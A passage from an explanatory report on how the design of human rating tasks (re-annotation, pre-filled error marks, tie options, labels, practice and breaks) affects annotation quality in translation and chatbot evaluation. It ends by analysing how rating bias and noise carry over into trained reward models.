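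Another way to catch missed errors is to have people check annotations that already exist. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators annotations that they, a colleague or an automatic system had made earlier. The raters could change or delete any of the marked errors and add new ones, but they didn't know who had made the original annotations. These are the results for Chinese–English:

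| Earlier annotations from | Errors kept unchanged | Errors changed or deleted | New errors per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 81.3% | 18.7% | 30 |
| Another rater | 61.9% | 38.1% | 59 |
| An automatic system | 48.0% | 52.0% | 174 |

Raters found many new errors even when they checked their own work. Riley and colleagues measured how often separate groups agreed about which of two translations was better. For Chinese–English, agreement rose from 0.526 for first-pass annotations to 0.566 when raters in one group rechecked their own work and raters in the other rechecked a colleague's. For English–German, it rose from 0.572 to 0.659. The groups had no raters in common, so copying can't explain the rise.

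However, rechecking roughly doubles the human work. A fair test would compare it with averaging two independent annotations, which takes about as much work and should also raise agreement. Starting from automatic annotations requires no second round of human work, and it still brought raters closer to the rechecked human annotations. It saved little time: 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

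Showing raters error marks in advance can also bias them toward accepting those marks. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false marks for major errors to one document in each language pair. Raters left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and one English–German rater left 78.8% unchanged. The false marks were on randomly chosen words that no human rater had marked, so they should have been easy to reject. Raters might accept more of an automatic system's mistakes, which are more plausible. Less experienced raters might also rely on the marks more than these professionals did.

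Suppose every rater sees the same major error marked where the translation has none. Under the usual MQM formula, a major error takes 5 points off the score. If a quarter of the raters keep the false error, the average score falls by 1.25 points, and adding more raters won't help if the same share keep it. The raters who keep it will also agree with each other, so agreement can rise without accuracy improving, as may have happened with the scored example in the chatbot experiment.

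Riley and colleagues mention a later study that started Error Span Annotation from automatic annotations, which carries the same risk. Developers could reduce this risk by recording each rater's own score before showing any annotations. They could then measure how far the annotations moved the score, though raters would have to do some of the work twice.

### Ties, labels, practice and breaks

**Tie options** are meant to reduce forced guesses, but they may lead raters to overlook small, real differences. For one pair of English–German translation systems in Song and colleagues' study, raters declared a tie in 37% of direct comparisons but gave equal error scores only 17% of the time when they judged the translations separately. Direct comparison also reversed the order of the two systems, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

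Developers can also turn close scores into ties after collecting them. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM, they treated scores within 5 points of each other as a tie. That margin may be too narrow. The fluency raters' repeated scores differed by 13.3 points on average. If PRISM's raters were equally variable and their errors followed a normal distribution, they would score two equally good responses within 5 points of each other only about 24% of the time, and the remaining pairs would be counted as preferences. The true figure is probably higher than 24%, since PRISM's participants could compare responses directly as they rated them.

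**Verbal labels** are meant to reduce differences in how raters use a scale by giving them common reference points. In Error Span Annotation, the labels run from "No meaning preserved" at 0 to "Perfect" at 100, with descriptions at 33 and 66. Kocmi and colleagues report that agreement rose after WMT added more descriptive labels in 2022. But ratings may then cluster at the labelled points, so a developer should count the ratings at those points as well as at round numbers. Raters who compare pairs may also need examples that deserve each grade, because "slightly better" doesn't describe something they can check, as the translation labels do.

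Practice rounds are meant to reduce misunderstandings of the task. Long and colleagues showed participants a video and gave them two practice attempts before each set of ten real ones. Kocmi and colleagues used an interactive tutorial. Both teams trained everyone, so neither study shows how much the training helped. Kocmi and colleagues' raters became about 0.17 seconds faster with each passage, which could mean they were learning the task or taking less care. Including responses of known quality would help show which. Practice with feedback can also teach every rater the developer's tastes, which would raise agreement and could add a shared bias.

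**Breaks** are meant to reduce fatigue and drift. Kocmi and colleagues' raters took breaks of a few minutes to several hours, but they chose when to take them, so the effect on quality is unknown. A break may also change how harshly someone scores when they return. Developers could test this by scheduling breaks at random and comparing scores for shared responses before and after them. Kirk and colleagues reduced fatigue by instructing the models to write no more than 50 words. The limit also reduced the influence of length, but it left PRISM with little evidence about how people rate long answers.

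### From the screen to the reward model

No published experiment appears to have changed the rating screen and measured the effect on a trained reward model. The closest is Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, which trained reward models on scores and choices from separate groups, but it compared two kinds of judgement rather than two versions of the same rating screen.

Better consistency doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Suppose ratings from an old screen have a noise variance of 180 and no bias. A new screen cuts the variance to 100 but adds a shared bias of 4 points in favour of some kinds of response. The expected squared errors for those responses are:

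| Ratings averaged | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 116 |
| 5 | 36 | 36 |
| 20 | 9 | 21 |

The new screen gives more accurate individual ratings and would do better on a consistency test. But if the bias depends on something visible in the text, the last row best predicts what a reward model will learn.

A developer could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning raters to two rating interfaces, with the same responses and the same total working time. They could then train a reward model on each set of ratings and test both models on pairs whose better response is known independently, such as an accurate answer and a copy with a planted mistake. If the test labels came from either interface, the model trained on that interface's ratings would have an unfair advantage.
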